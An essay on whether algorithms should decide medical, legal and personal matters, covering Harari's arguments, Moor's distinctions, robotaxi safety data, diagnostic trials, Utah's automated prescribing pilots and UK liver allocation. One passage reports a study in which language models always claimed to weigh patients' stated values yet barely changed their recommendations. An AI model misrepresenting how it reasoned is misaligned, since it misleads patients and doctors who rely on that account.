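# Whether AI Should Decide Matters of Life, Death, Marriage and Harm

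## Harari's argument and the ways a decision can pass to a machine

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of software to make, or help people make, choices that people once made unaided. People use it to pick films, rank patients for transplants, estimate whether defendants will reoffend and select targets in war. Some of these systems only give advice, while others make the decision before anyone has looked at the case.

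Yuval Noah Harari, a historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the author of *Sapiens*, *Homo Deus* and *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, gives the best-known popular account of where this leads. He argues that authority over the largest human choices (who receives treatment, who dies, whom to marry, whom to trust) is passing from people and governments to algorithms, and that this can happen without anyone deciding that it should.

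### Four premises

Harari places his argument within a history of authority. In medieval Europe, he said in a talk published as the Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), people who wanted to know who should rule or how to live asked God, usually through a priest or a book. Over the last two or three centuries, humanism moved that authority to human feelings, those of voters in politics and customers in the economy. He thinks the next worldview will be what he calls "dataism", which gives authority to data and to whoever has the computing power to analyse them. He relies on four premises to explain why people would accept this last move.

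1. Feelings and choices are the product of biochemical processing, and an observer can in principle predict them.
2. A system with enough data about a person will know that person better than the person does.
3. It is reasonable to follow whoever knows better.
4. People who see this work hand over more of their decisions, and lose the skill of deciding.

The conclusion is that authority moves to algorithms although no law transfers it.

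Harari bases premise 1 on a fairly blunt naturalism. In Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, an interview about *21 Lessons*, he described fear, anger and love as biochemical processes that a device could diagnose much as a doctor diagnoses flu. A sensor might rate a man's anger at 6.8 out of 10 while he insists he is calm. Harari added that nature contains only deterministic processes, random ones and mixtures of the two, and that none of these amounts to freedom. In his view, people act on their desires but do not choose them.

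Premise 2 adds data to the argument, which Harari illustrated in the Carnegie Council talk with the example of an e-reader. Amazon's Kindle can record which pages a reader takes slowly and where she gives up. With a camera and face recognition, it could also register when she laughs or gets bored. With biometric sensors, which he thought were five to ten years away, Amazon would have her heart rate and blood pressure for every sentence of *War and Peace*, and would keep that data after she had forgotten most of the book. A firm with such records could recommend what to study, whom to date and whom to vote for.

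Premise 3 sets a low bar because the algorithm only has to be better than the average human, and Harari thinks the average human chooses degrees and spouses rather badly. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he asked whether a client would follow a human financial consultant with a life story the client can sympathise with, or an AI consultant that has no life story or emotions but gives better advice. The question appears in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

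This argument has two gaps. An adviser that beats the average person may still do worse than a particular person, who may know things about herself that no sensor records. And "better" means better at the system's objective, which is the quantity its designers built it to predict or maximise, such as years of life gained. Most investors want roughly the same thing from financial advice, but it is much less clear what a system that recommends spouses should maximise, or who should choose.

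Harari's evidence for premise 4 is mostly about navigation. In his example, Google Maps tells a driver to turn left, but she follows her instinct to turn right and ends up in a traffic jam, so next time she follows the app. After a couple of years, she no longer knows her own city. Harari told *Nautilus* that she still has the authority in theory, but that in practice it has been shifting to the algorithm. Harari (2018) made the same claim about search engines in his *Atlantic* essay *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, arguing that the more people rely on Google for answers, the less able they are to find information without it. He presents these as everyday observations and gives no measurements.

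### What Harari predicts and what he recommends

Harari told his 2017 audience that he was offering possibilities and "not forecasts", and his argument is not advice to obey the machine. He said that technology gives people options, and pointed to a satellite photograph of the two Koreas at night, one bright and one dark, although both had encountered the same electricity. He has since grown bolder. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reported that he told *The Economist* in August 2026 that AIs will take control within ten years, but immediately added that this is not inevitable.

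His recommendations are more selective than his predictions. When Nautilus asked why people should not let computers decide, he answered that in some cases this would be a very good idea. Road traffic kills more than a million people a year, almost always through human error, and he thought that computer-driven cars might prevent 90% of accidents. He thought it a bad idea to give algorithms the authority to decide what to study, where to live, whom to marry and whom to vote for. He is optimistic about computers in medicine. In Noema's *Human History 'Will End When Men Become Gods'* he predicted that a villager in Colombia would soon get better medical care from a smartphone than the president of the United States got from human doctors.

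So the line he draws does not follow the stakes. Bad driving and bad medicine kill people, and a bad choice of degree seldom does. Most of the items on his forbidden list are identity-defining choices, meaning choices, such as marriage, parenthood or vocation, that partly settle who the chooser becomes. (Voting fits less well. It matters because of what it does to everyone else.)

Harari fears that the algorithm would choose well, rather than that it would choose badly. In the *Atlantic*, he argued that people understand life as a drama of decision-making, in religion and politics as much as in fiction, and asked what becomes of the drama when someone else makes the decisions. He imagined Anna Karenina asking Siri, Apple's voice assistant, whether to stay with Karenin or elope with Vronsky. Hamlet and Macbeth would have much more comfortable lives if an algorithm made their crucial decisions,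 he wrote, but he wondered what kind of lives those would be. He told Nautilus that films in which robots rebel are comforting because their message is that nobody can do a better job than a human being.

His recommendation therefore depends on the value of deciding for oneself, which he conveys through novels and plays more than he argues for it. The recommendation also fits poorly with premise 1. If free will is a myth and Anna never chose her desires, it is not obvious what she loses by asking Siri. His best reply is probably that deciding is a skill and a practice worth keeping whether or not the will is free, and premise 4 is about losing that skill.

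His practical proposals have changed with the technology. In 2018 he wanted governments to regulate the ownership of data and societies to spend as much money and time on developing the human mind as on AI. In October 2026, according to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he told a London audience to use existing AI in medicine and transport and not to race to superintelligence, but he explicitly declined to call for a halt to AI development. A few months earlier, according to Infobae's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026), he had asked for a ban on AI friends and partners for children, rules that make clear who is human and who is a machine, and laws that deny AI legal personhood for now.

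### From the smartphone to the bank and the army

In his 2018 essay, Harari described AI as a tool and a weapon, and wrote that people should fear it because it will probably always obey its human masters. His 2026 position is nearly the reverse. According to The Nerve's report, he told an audience that AIs are "agents, not tools" because they can make decisions by themselves. His examples have also changed, from private individuals with phones to institutions.

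Harari calls AI control of the financial system almost inevitable, according to *The Economist*'s own summary of the August interview, carried in the Hindustan Times' *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI*. Human finance governs the lives of cows and chickens that do not know finance exists, and he expects people to be in the same position in about ten years. Mint's *Harari's warning* describes how this would happen. Finance is already too complex for most people, so they let AI make more of the decisions. The AI then creates still more complex products, and when a crash comes, policymakers may have no choice but to do what the AI recommends.

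Harari extends the point to administration generally. In an interview that Business Today reported in October 2026, he argued that humans took over the planet by building bureaucracies, yet they evolved in forests and find offices alien. He called AIs "bureaucratic natives". His biggest fear is a "collective dementia" in which people keep living under legal and financial systems they can no longer understand. In The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), he and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, also discussed whether much greater intelligence will make the world harder to understand.

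Harari's starkest new example is war. In the interview that Antena 3 reported, he said that people still pull the trigger but that AI increasingly selects the targets. This is nominal human control, in which a person formally approves each decision but in practice accepts the system's output. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Another is speed, since nobody can review in seconds what a computer assembled from more material than a person could read in a lifetime.

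Harari worried about institutions from the start. In 2017 he described a bank that refuses a loan and cannot explain why, because it uses an algorithm to find patterns that its staff cannot see. He told Noema that such systems could discriminate against a person as an individual rather than as a member of a group, leaving the victim no movement to join. His argument now gives institutions more weight. A trading system does not need to know anybody's heart rate, so the 2026 version can do without premises 1 and 2 and rest on the other two, plus a new claim that institutions will grow too complex for people to check.

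It also gives some reason to doubt the conclusion that no law transfers authority. In the interview that Infobae summarised, Harari pointed out that an AI cannot at present hold a bank account because it has no legal personality. He took an Argentine decision to authorise companies run by non-human entities as a sign that this could change. At Davos he asked leaders whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons. In finance, then, a law could transfer much of the authority, but even without one, an AI can direct a fund while a human signs for it.

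### Whether people are algorithms, and whether it matters

The usual objection to premise 1 is that people are not algorithms. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI research, stated it precisely in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that people take in a situation as a whole and pick out what matters without any analysis they could report, and concluded that all intelligent behaviour involves capacities that no programmer can program. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) accepted this description but rejected the conclusion. A process of which people are unaware may still follow computable rules, because behaviour that seems to follow no rules at one level can follow them at the level below. Moor illustrated the human advantage with a pun about Christopher Columbus and "global recognition", which any reader gets at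 once but no computer of 1979 could. People no longer have that advantage, which lends some support to his caution about declaring limits in advance.

Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who interviewed Harari at Davos, raised a different version of this objection. A human brain takes about twenty years to develop and is the product of a life of feeling, and in her view an artificial one is fundamentally different. Harari had already said in his speech, transcribed by Digital Watch, that there is no evidence that AIs feel anything. Tracey's objection is a good argument against the idea that machines resemble people, but a much weaker one against the idea that they can predict people, because predicting something does not require resembling it.

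The argument can work without premise 1, using only the weaker claim that some choices are regular enough for an outsider with data to predict their outcomes better than the chooser can. That is an empirical claim, true of some decisions and perhaps false of others. Harari has also offered an even more modest version, in which premise 2 can be false as long as enough people believe it. He conceded to Noema that the supreme authority of algorithms may turn out to be "just a myth", but said that people would grant it anyway, as they have granted authority to religions.

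If premise 1 is true, every human choice can in principle be predicted. Without it, Harari has to argue separately for each kind of decision. Even if he succeeded with all of them, he would still need to show that machines should make the decisions they can predict, since being able to predict a woman's vote with certainty doesn't give a pollster the right to cast it.

### Moor's distinctions

Moor's distinction between two senses of making a decision helps clarify that last point. In the narrow sense, it means selecting an option, as when someone picks a card for a magician. In the broad sense, it means finding out what the options are, weighing them and choosing on that basis. Moor argued that computers already did both. His example was Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored each resulting position with a polynomial, adjusted the weights of the terms as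 it gained experience, and eventually beat a champion. Moor held that the program made decisions even though it calculated and was presumably not conscious, since people also decide many things without being aware of how, or even that they are deciding.

In these terms, Harari's remark about targets is that the officer who approves a strike still decides in the narrow sense, but most of the deciding in the broad sense has happened elsewhere.

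Moor also distinguished the power to decide from the ability to decide. Many people may have the ability to make presidential decisions, but only one at a time has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution. Harari's premises are about ability, while his conclusion is about power, and only premise 3 connects them. Power and ability can also be separate in medicine. A surrogate is a person who makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot make them, and under the rule of substituted judgment the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. A husband may hold that power and still be worse than a program at working out what the patient would have chosen. Some decisions may be non-delegable, meaning that a particular person or body must make them, even if another would decide more accurately. If such decisions exist, evidence of superior ability does not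 change who should make them.

The distinction between clear and fuzzy standards weakens Harari's argument most. Under a clear standard, anyone can tell afterwards whether a decision was right. Betting on a horse race is an example, and a bettor who keeps picking winners need not explain how. Under a fuzzy standard, at least some decisions can't be marked right or wrong in this way. Moor's examples are choosing a career and grading student essays. Because no clear record of success can build up, the decision-maker's reasons matter more. Moor thought computers could compete here too, and cited MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on antibiotics. It applied more than 200 rules, could explain which ones had led to its recommendation, and in an early evaluation produced therapies that experts found acceptable in 75% of cases.

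Harari's driver learned to trust Google Maps because she could compare journeys by a clear standard, whether she arrived on time. Harari supposes that people will learn to trust algorithms about marriage in the same way. But people who marry on an algorithm's advice never see how the other marriage would have gone. The test he mentions, regret after ten years, comes late and reflects only the marriage they chose. People may still extend their trust from navigation to marriage without comparable evidence. That would make premise 4 true as a claim about psychology, but premise 3 would still be unsupported.

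Fuzziness is different from disagreement about values. A value-laden decision is one that facts and predictions alone cannot settle, because it depends on how goods and harms are weighed. Deciding how much to slow traffic to prevent one more injury is value-laden, even though injuries are easy to count. Moor would leave almost every decision to computers except the choice of basic goals and values.

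### From advice to replacement

"Letting AI decide" covers several arrangements, which differ in what remains for the person to do.

| Arrangement | The system's part | The person's part | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Offers a prediction, score or recommendation | Considers the case and decides | MYCIN and the physician |
| Default | Sets an option that takes effect unless someone changes it | Can choose otherwise, with some effort | A route already running on a navigation app |
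| Filter | Determines which options or cases a person sees | Chooses among those that remain | A list of targets for an officer to approve |
| Human veto | Decides, and acts unless someone intervenes | Can stop or reverse the decision | A self-driving car with a driver ready to take the wheel |
| Replacement | Decides and acts | None before the decision takes effect | A driverless taxi; an automatic loan refusal |

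Advice, or decision support, means that software gives a person a prediction, score or recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. The advice is often a risk score, which is a number or category for how likely someone is to do or suffer some harm within a set period. The bottom two rows are delegation, which gives a system the power to settle a matter, with or without a human right to override it. Replacement is delegation in which no human considers the individual case before the decision takes effect. Defaults and filters are harder to classify. A filter looks like decision support to the officer choosing from the list, but it has already settled the matter for everything it left off.

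A system's official place on this scale can differ from its real one. If a physician accepts every recommendation unread, a system the hospital bought for advice is close to replacing the physician's judgment. The useful evidence is how often people depart from the system's output, whether they had the time and information to do so, and whether they were right when they did. Harari's claim that authority moves without a law means that systems move down this table in practice while their official classification stays at the top.

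### Driverless cars

In driverless taxis, the machine has officially replaced the human driver, and the standard for judging it is about as clear as standards get. Waymo, the Alphabet-backed company that operates such taxis in several American cities, has published results for more than 270 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The Waymo safety data show 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury (841 fewer), 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or worse (55 fewer), and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off.

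Those figures imply roughly 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025, or 0.7 per million miles compared with 3.8. For serious injuries, they imply about three crashes compared with 58. Because three is such a small count, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99% through chance alone, even if the human benchmark were exact. That range is still very good news, and it includes the 90% that Harari guessed for accidents in general.

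Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand, so the results may be weaker elsewhere. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, studied an earlier and smaller sample of about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile across four markets, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). This figure is consistent with the earlier percentage because a police-reportable crash may not injure anyone.

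In 1979, when self-driving cars were still imaginary, Moor considered whether people should be able to override them. He wrote that if computers drove more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever people overrode them, there would be a persuasive moral and prudential case for removing the override. The Waymo figures support the first half of his condition, but they provide no evidence on the effect of overrides because passengers in the back seat cannot take the wheel.

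We can justify this kind of replacement with very little of Harari's argument. The car does not have to know its passenger better than she knows herself, and she still decides where to go. People will probably lose the skill of driving, as predicted in premise 4, but few would say they had lost part of who they are. Outsiders can also use the standard to catch the system failing. In the Institute's study, researchers could establish by counting that Austin was the one city where Waymo's cars crashed more often than human drivers did.

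## Diagnosing and treating hospital patients

The case for automating diagnosis is stronger than for almost any other decision that a life may depend on, because someone can usually check a diagnosis afterwards. A patient with chest pain either has a clot in the lung or doesn't, and a scan, an operation or the course of the illness will normally show which. In Moor's terms this is a clear standard, so a diagnostic system can build up a track record as Waymo's cars have on the road. It is harder to judge whether a treatment was the right choice, although doctors often diagnose and choose a treatment in the same conversation.

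### Doctors and a language model on the same patients

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), a *Science* paper from Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, tested a language model on 76 real patients from the hospital's emergency room. The model and two attending physicians listed possible diagnoses at three points in each case: triage, the first examination by an emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, they worked from the same text in the patient's record. Two other physicians graded the lists without being told who had written them, and for more than 80% of the lists they said they couldn't tell who had.

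The model was o1, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since replaced several times, so the results probably understate what current models can do. The table gives the share of patients for whom each participant named the exact diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
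| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the model was right about 51 patients, while one doctor was right about 42 and the other about 38. Its lead was largest at this stage, when the record held the least information and the decision was most urgent. By admission, its lead over the better doctor had shrunk to two patients. The researchers told the Czech broadcaster ČT24 that they had not cleaned up the records for the model.

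This is a strong result about reading records, but emergency doctors do much more. They see how grey a patient looks and hear how he breathes, which the two physicians in the comparison could not do. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, complained in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the press release had oversold the paper. The model gave second opinions on a diagnosis but did not manage patients in real time. Brodeur and colleagues similarly acknowledge that emergency decisions are often about who needs a bed and what to do immediately.

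Even the standard is a little unclear, since the two graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists they both marked. A count of correct diagnoses also gives every miss the same weight, although missing a heart attack is far worse than missing a sprain. In a separate experiment on teaching cases, an early version of o1 was not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses that are most dangerous to overlook. A hospital that wanted to replace its diagnosticians would first have to decide how many extra false alarms it would accept to avoid missing one dangerous diagnosis, which it cannot determine from accuracy figures.

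The paper's most striking result, which deserves more caution, is that the model scored 89% on five written cases about how to manage a patient, while physicians with conventional resources scored 34%. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a response by allenlimd, argues that this gap cannot be cleanly attributed to the model's superiority. The doubt is understandable, since a scheme that awards points for each appropriate step tends to favour whoever writes down the most steps.

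### The Swedish mammography trial

The Boston researchers compared answers on paper, but a Swedish team tested AI in a working screening programme and then tracked which women developed cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) describes how the team randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, AI software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and marked suspicious areas for them.

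Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detection did not bring more false alarms. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* summarises earlier results from the trial, in which AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

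The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found between two screening rounds after the first found nothing. They are the best available check on a negative result. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women compared with 93. That is 12% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The result does not show that AI prevents interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and they narrowly succeeded.

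At least one radiologist looked at every scan, so the trial also did not test replacing radiologists entirely. The software decided which women's scans got a second reading, and those it judged to be at low risk had their scans read by only one radiologist. The trial is good evidence for that arrangement, but it provides little evidence about what would happen without the remaining radiologist.

### Whether the doctor should keep the last word

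Letting a doctor veto a model's answers is a safety measure with no downside only if she can tell which answers are right and which are wrong. If she can't, she may overrule correct ones.

The triage figures show how demanding this is. Suppose that ten of the better doctor's 42 correct diagnoses were ones the model missed. Then both were right about 32 patients, and only the model was right about another 19. A doctor who always knew whom to trust would get 61 patients right, ten more than the model alone. But if she keeps all ten of her own good answers, she must still switch to the model's answer in more than nine of the other 19 cases to beat it. If she lets the model talk her out of five of her ten, she must switch in more than 14. (The overlap of ten is invented; the logic holds for any overlap.)

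In trials, doctors have mostly fallen short of this. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. The median scores, which Brodeur and colleagues reproduce, were 92% for GPT-4 alone, 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it. In a second trial, on managing patients, GPT-4 raised doctors' scores, but they took longer and still did no better than the model alone.

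Vaccaro and colleagues had described the general pattern in 2024, in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, they found that pairing improved results when the human was better than the model, but when the model was better, the pair did worse than the model alone. Goh's doctors did no worse with GPT-4 than without it, but they missed most of the benefit it could have given them.

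Teams of doctors and models did somewhat better in later work. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, also covered in *AI Consilium*, the doctor and the model each assessed the case, and the system then wrote a synthesis that highlighted where they disagreed. Doctors who saw the model's opinion first reached 85% accuracy and those who saw it second reached 82%, compared with 75% for doctors with conventional resources, but the teams still did not beat the model alone. Doctors gained less from Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. In a randomised trial reported by MedPage Today (2026), they spent less time on rheumatology cases when using it, but their accuracy hardly changed.

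Part of the explanation is that doctors do not change their minds often enough when the advice is good. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who were wrong at first corrected themselves after AI advice in 35% to 47% of cases, depending on the physician. Some of the advice was presumably wrong too, so this understates how persuadable they were, but many errors still remained. Doctors also follow bad advice. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased recommendations. The clinicians' accuracy fell, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not fully protect them. This tendency, called automation bias, undermines the usual argument for giving doctors a veto, which is that they will catch the AI's strange mistakes.

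In August 2026, Medical Economics concluded that doctors who oversee AI might make care worse. That now seems more likely than not, on average, for diagnosis from a written record. But that doesn't mean the same is true at the bedside, where a doctor can notice that a patient is confused, or that he flinches when she presses on his abdomen. The model lacks this information, and trials on written cases don't measure what the doctor adds by collecting it. This is a reason to have a doctor in the room, but a weaker reason to let her overrule the model's diagnosis once it has her observations.

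The veto also depends on a skill that may fade. Harari's example of lost skill was a driver who no longer knows her own city, and a similar loss may have happened in endoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish endoscopists who had begun to use AI that highlights polyps during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients than before its introduction. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the drop, and it covered too few clinics to show how general the effect is. But if the effect is real, doctors who are kept as a check on a hospital's AI will become less able to catch its mistakes the longer they use it.

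Hospitals could slow this by having doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's. Everett's trial suggests that this would do little harm to performance, since doctors did about equally well whether they saw the model's diagnosis before or after making their own. Many hospitals would be tempted not to do it, probably because it would save less time than accepting the model's answer.

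### Prescribing without a doctor in Utah

Utah went further than trials in January 2026, when it set aside some of its rules so that a company called Doctronic could test automated prescription renewals. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, patients pay $4 and can renew any of 190 common drugs, but not painkillers, ADHD drugs or injectables. The software may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan, and it must refer complex or contradictory cases to a physician.

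The pilot reduces physician review in stages, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews each one soon afterwards. In the third, the software renews prescriptions by itself and clinicians check a random sample. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) puts the thresholds at 250 requests reviewed beforehand in each group of medicines, then 1,000 reviewed afterwards.

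In October 2026, a doctor still had to approve each AI prescription renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), so early headlines about AI renewing prescriptions alone were premature. The software had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When it did not recommend renewal, they thought it too cautious 31% of the time. Nonalgorithmic cites figures from the radio station KUER showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. Doctronic, which makes the software, reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events.

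Doctors objected to the way Utah did this as well as to the risk. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for an immediate suspension. The department refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every decision. Alan Smith, the board's head, said in AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that officials had in effect told members they had no say. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that about three months in, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

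Since October, another company, Nolla Health, has gone beyond renewals to first prescriptions. Its app scores a patient's acne from photographs of the face and prescribes from a list of eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 within a week or so, then spot-checks at least 10% once a month. To move from one stage to the next, Nolla must match the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a case that called for immediate referral to a doctor, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The law firm adds that Utah has only promised not to enforce certain state rules, so patients can still sue and federal law still applies.

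These terms are sensible for acne cream but would be less convincing for riskier drugs. Even if reviewers find no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 1.2%, and after 100 clean prescriptions it could be as high as about 3%. Judging the software by its agreement with doctors also rewards it for repeating their mistakes and penalises it for being right when they are wrong, which may be fairly often by the Boston figures. Whether patients end up healthier, or in hospital less, would be a better test, but it takes longer and needs many more patients.

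Nolla's chief executive also said that each prescription will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it. In the last phase, that clinician may never see the case. The name is then useful for showing whom to hold responsible, but it does not assure a pharmacist that a doctor has considered the patient.

### Two patients with the same scan

Many treatment decisions involve hard choices about values, though renewing a blood-pressure drug for a stable patient involves few. In their commentary *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* (Weinstein, 2026), James Weinstein, a surgeon who works for Microsoft, and the physician Ogan Gurel give several examples: surgery, radiation or monitoring for low-risk prostate cancer; a procedure or medication for an irregular heartbeat; and an operation or physical therapy for back pain. They argue that the medical differences between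 the options are often small and that the treatment's fit with the patient's life matters most.

In a hypothetical case, a roofer and a retired accountant with back pain have identical scans and identical chances of every outcome. They know these chances from a perfect model. The roofer will lose his business if he is off work for a year. The accountant can live with the pain and most wants to avoid getting worse. Each rates the possible outcomes from 0 to 100. All numbers in this example are invented.

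| Outcome | Chance with surgery | Chance with physical therapy | Value to the roofer | Value to the accountant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered within three months | 75% | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| Recovered after a year | 0% | 65% | 40 | 95 |
| No better | 15% | 35% | 20 | 80 |
| Permanently worse | 10% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of each option is the sum of each outcome's chance times its value. For the roofer, surgery comes to 75 + 3 = 78 and therapy to 26 + 7 = 33, so he should have the operation. For the accountant, surgery comes to 75 + 12 = 87 and therapy to about 62 + 28 = 90, so he should have therapy instead.

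The first two columns of numbers come from diagnosis and prediction, and the last two from what each man values. A better model can improve the first two, and this may well change what someone should do. If the chance of permanent harm fell to 5% and the chance of fast recovery rose to 80%, surgery would be the better choice for the accountant too. But even a perfectly accurate model could not supply the last two columns. A system that used the average of the two men's values would recommend surgery to both, by 82.5 to about 61, and would be wrong about the accountant without making a medical mistake. This is the gap in Harari's premise 3 again, because which advice is "better" depends on whose values are used.

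This argument supports the patient's authority more than the doctor's. A surgeon who likes operating may be no better a guide to the accountant's wishes than a computer is. (When the patient is unconscious, someone has to estimate his values, and when treatment is scarce, other people's needs count as well. Both make the problem harder.)

Weinstein and Gurel hold that AI cannot address the question "What matters most to you?" That seems too strong, because a doctor also has to ask the patient to learn the answer, and a chatbot can ask too. The important issue is whether the chatbot then changes its advice by the right amount.

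### When patients say what they want

Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested four models: GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. He gave each model two cases drawn from real care notes, one about cancer and one about a heart condition. He presented each case either without a patient preference or with one of twelve statements, such as that quality of life mattered more to the patient than length of life. The model then recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was, from 1 to 5.

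The models' responses always included a claim to have taken the patient's values into account, but their recommendations changed by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points out of a possible 4. In the cases where Basu could specify which direction a patient's statement implied, DeepSeek-R1's recommendations always moved in that direction, while Gemini 3 Pro's did so only 62.5% of the time. Statements about risk and quality of life had the largest effects, and statements about how much the patient wanted to decide for herself had the smallest.

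When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2's advice averaged 3.5 on the scale, while Claude's and Gemini's averaged 2.0. That 1.5-point difference is larger than the average effect of anything a patient said. In this experiment, a hospital's choice of model therefore affected the advice more than the patient's wishes did, and most patients would not know which model their hospital had bought.

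The study is small, with two cases and 104 trials, each run once, and the models scored the aggressiveness of their own advice. It has no human comparison, so doctors might do no better. A small shift in the advice isn't always a mistake, because a patient with a dangerous heart problem may need the same treatment whatever she prefers, and nobody established how far the advice should have moved. But the finding that models always acknowledge a preference and often barely act on it is worrying even at this scale, because the acknowledgement is the part a patient or a busy doctor will read.

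Basu also tried some remedies on GPT-5.2. Telling it to list the patient's values before reasoning made its advice slightly less responsive. Making it score every treatment option against several criteria, much as in the table above, raised the share of shifts in the right direction from 50% to 62.5%, but there were so few trials that this increase could easily be due to chance.

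## Dividing scarce organs

The roofer and the accountant could each have the treatment that suited him, but there are fewer donated livers than patients who need one. Asking each patient what matters most to him doesn't settle who should get a liver, since nearly all of them want to live. Somebody has to compare how much different patients would gain, and the UK now uses a formula to do this for many adults.

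NHS Blood and Transplant, which manages organ donation in the UK, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme on 20 March 2018. Until then, as *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* describes, a transplant centre usually got the livers offered from its own area and chose which of its patients to treat. The service now offers many livers to named patients anywhere in the country, whom it chooses using the Transplant Benefit Score.

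### How the score works

The score comes from ordinary survival statistics. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues used national records to fit one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then simulated who would have received livers in a separate group of patients.

The scheme covers livers from donors who have died from a brain injury, which make up about half the supply. Priority goes to the most urgent patients, some children, and people who need several organs. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out what happens to an adult donor's liver after these groups have been considered.

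1. A random draw sends the liver to one of two lists. It has a 90% chance of going to the list for chronic liver disease and liver cancer, and a 10% chance of going to a list for other conditions, where patients rank by waiting time.
2. On the first list, the computer keeps patients with a suitable blood group whose weight is within 20 kg of the donor's.
3. It predicts how long each of them would survive without a transplant, using data such as age, blood tests and, for cancer patients, the size and number of tumours.
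4. It predicts how long each would survive with this particular liver, taking into account facts about the donor such as age, diabetes and cause of death.
5. It subtracts the first prediction from the second. The patient with the largest difference gets the first offer.

The policy lists 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor. The score covers only the next five years. It is roughly the number of those years the patient can expect to live with this liver, minus the number he can expect to live without it.

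According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the health service considered three goals for allocating livers, each of which would pick a different person. Ranking by need would put the sickest patients first, and ranking by utility would favour those likely to live longest after the operation. The service chose to rank by benefit, which is how much longer a patient is predicted to live with a transplant than without one. This favours people who would probably die soon without a transplant but do well with one.

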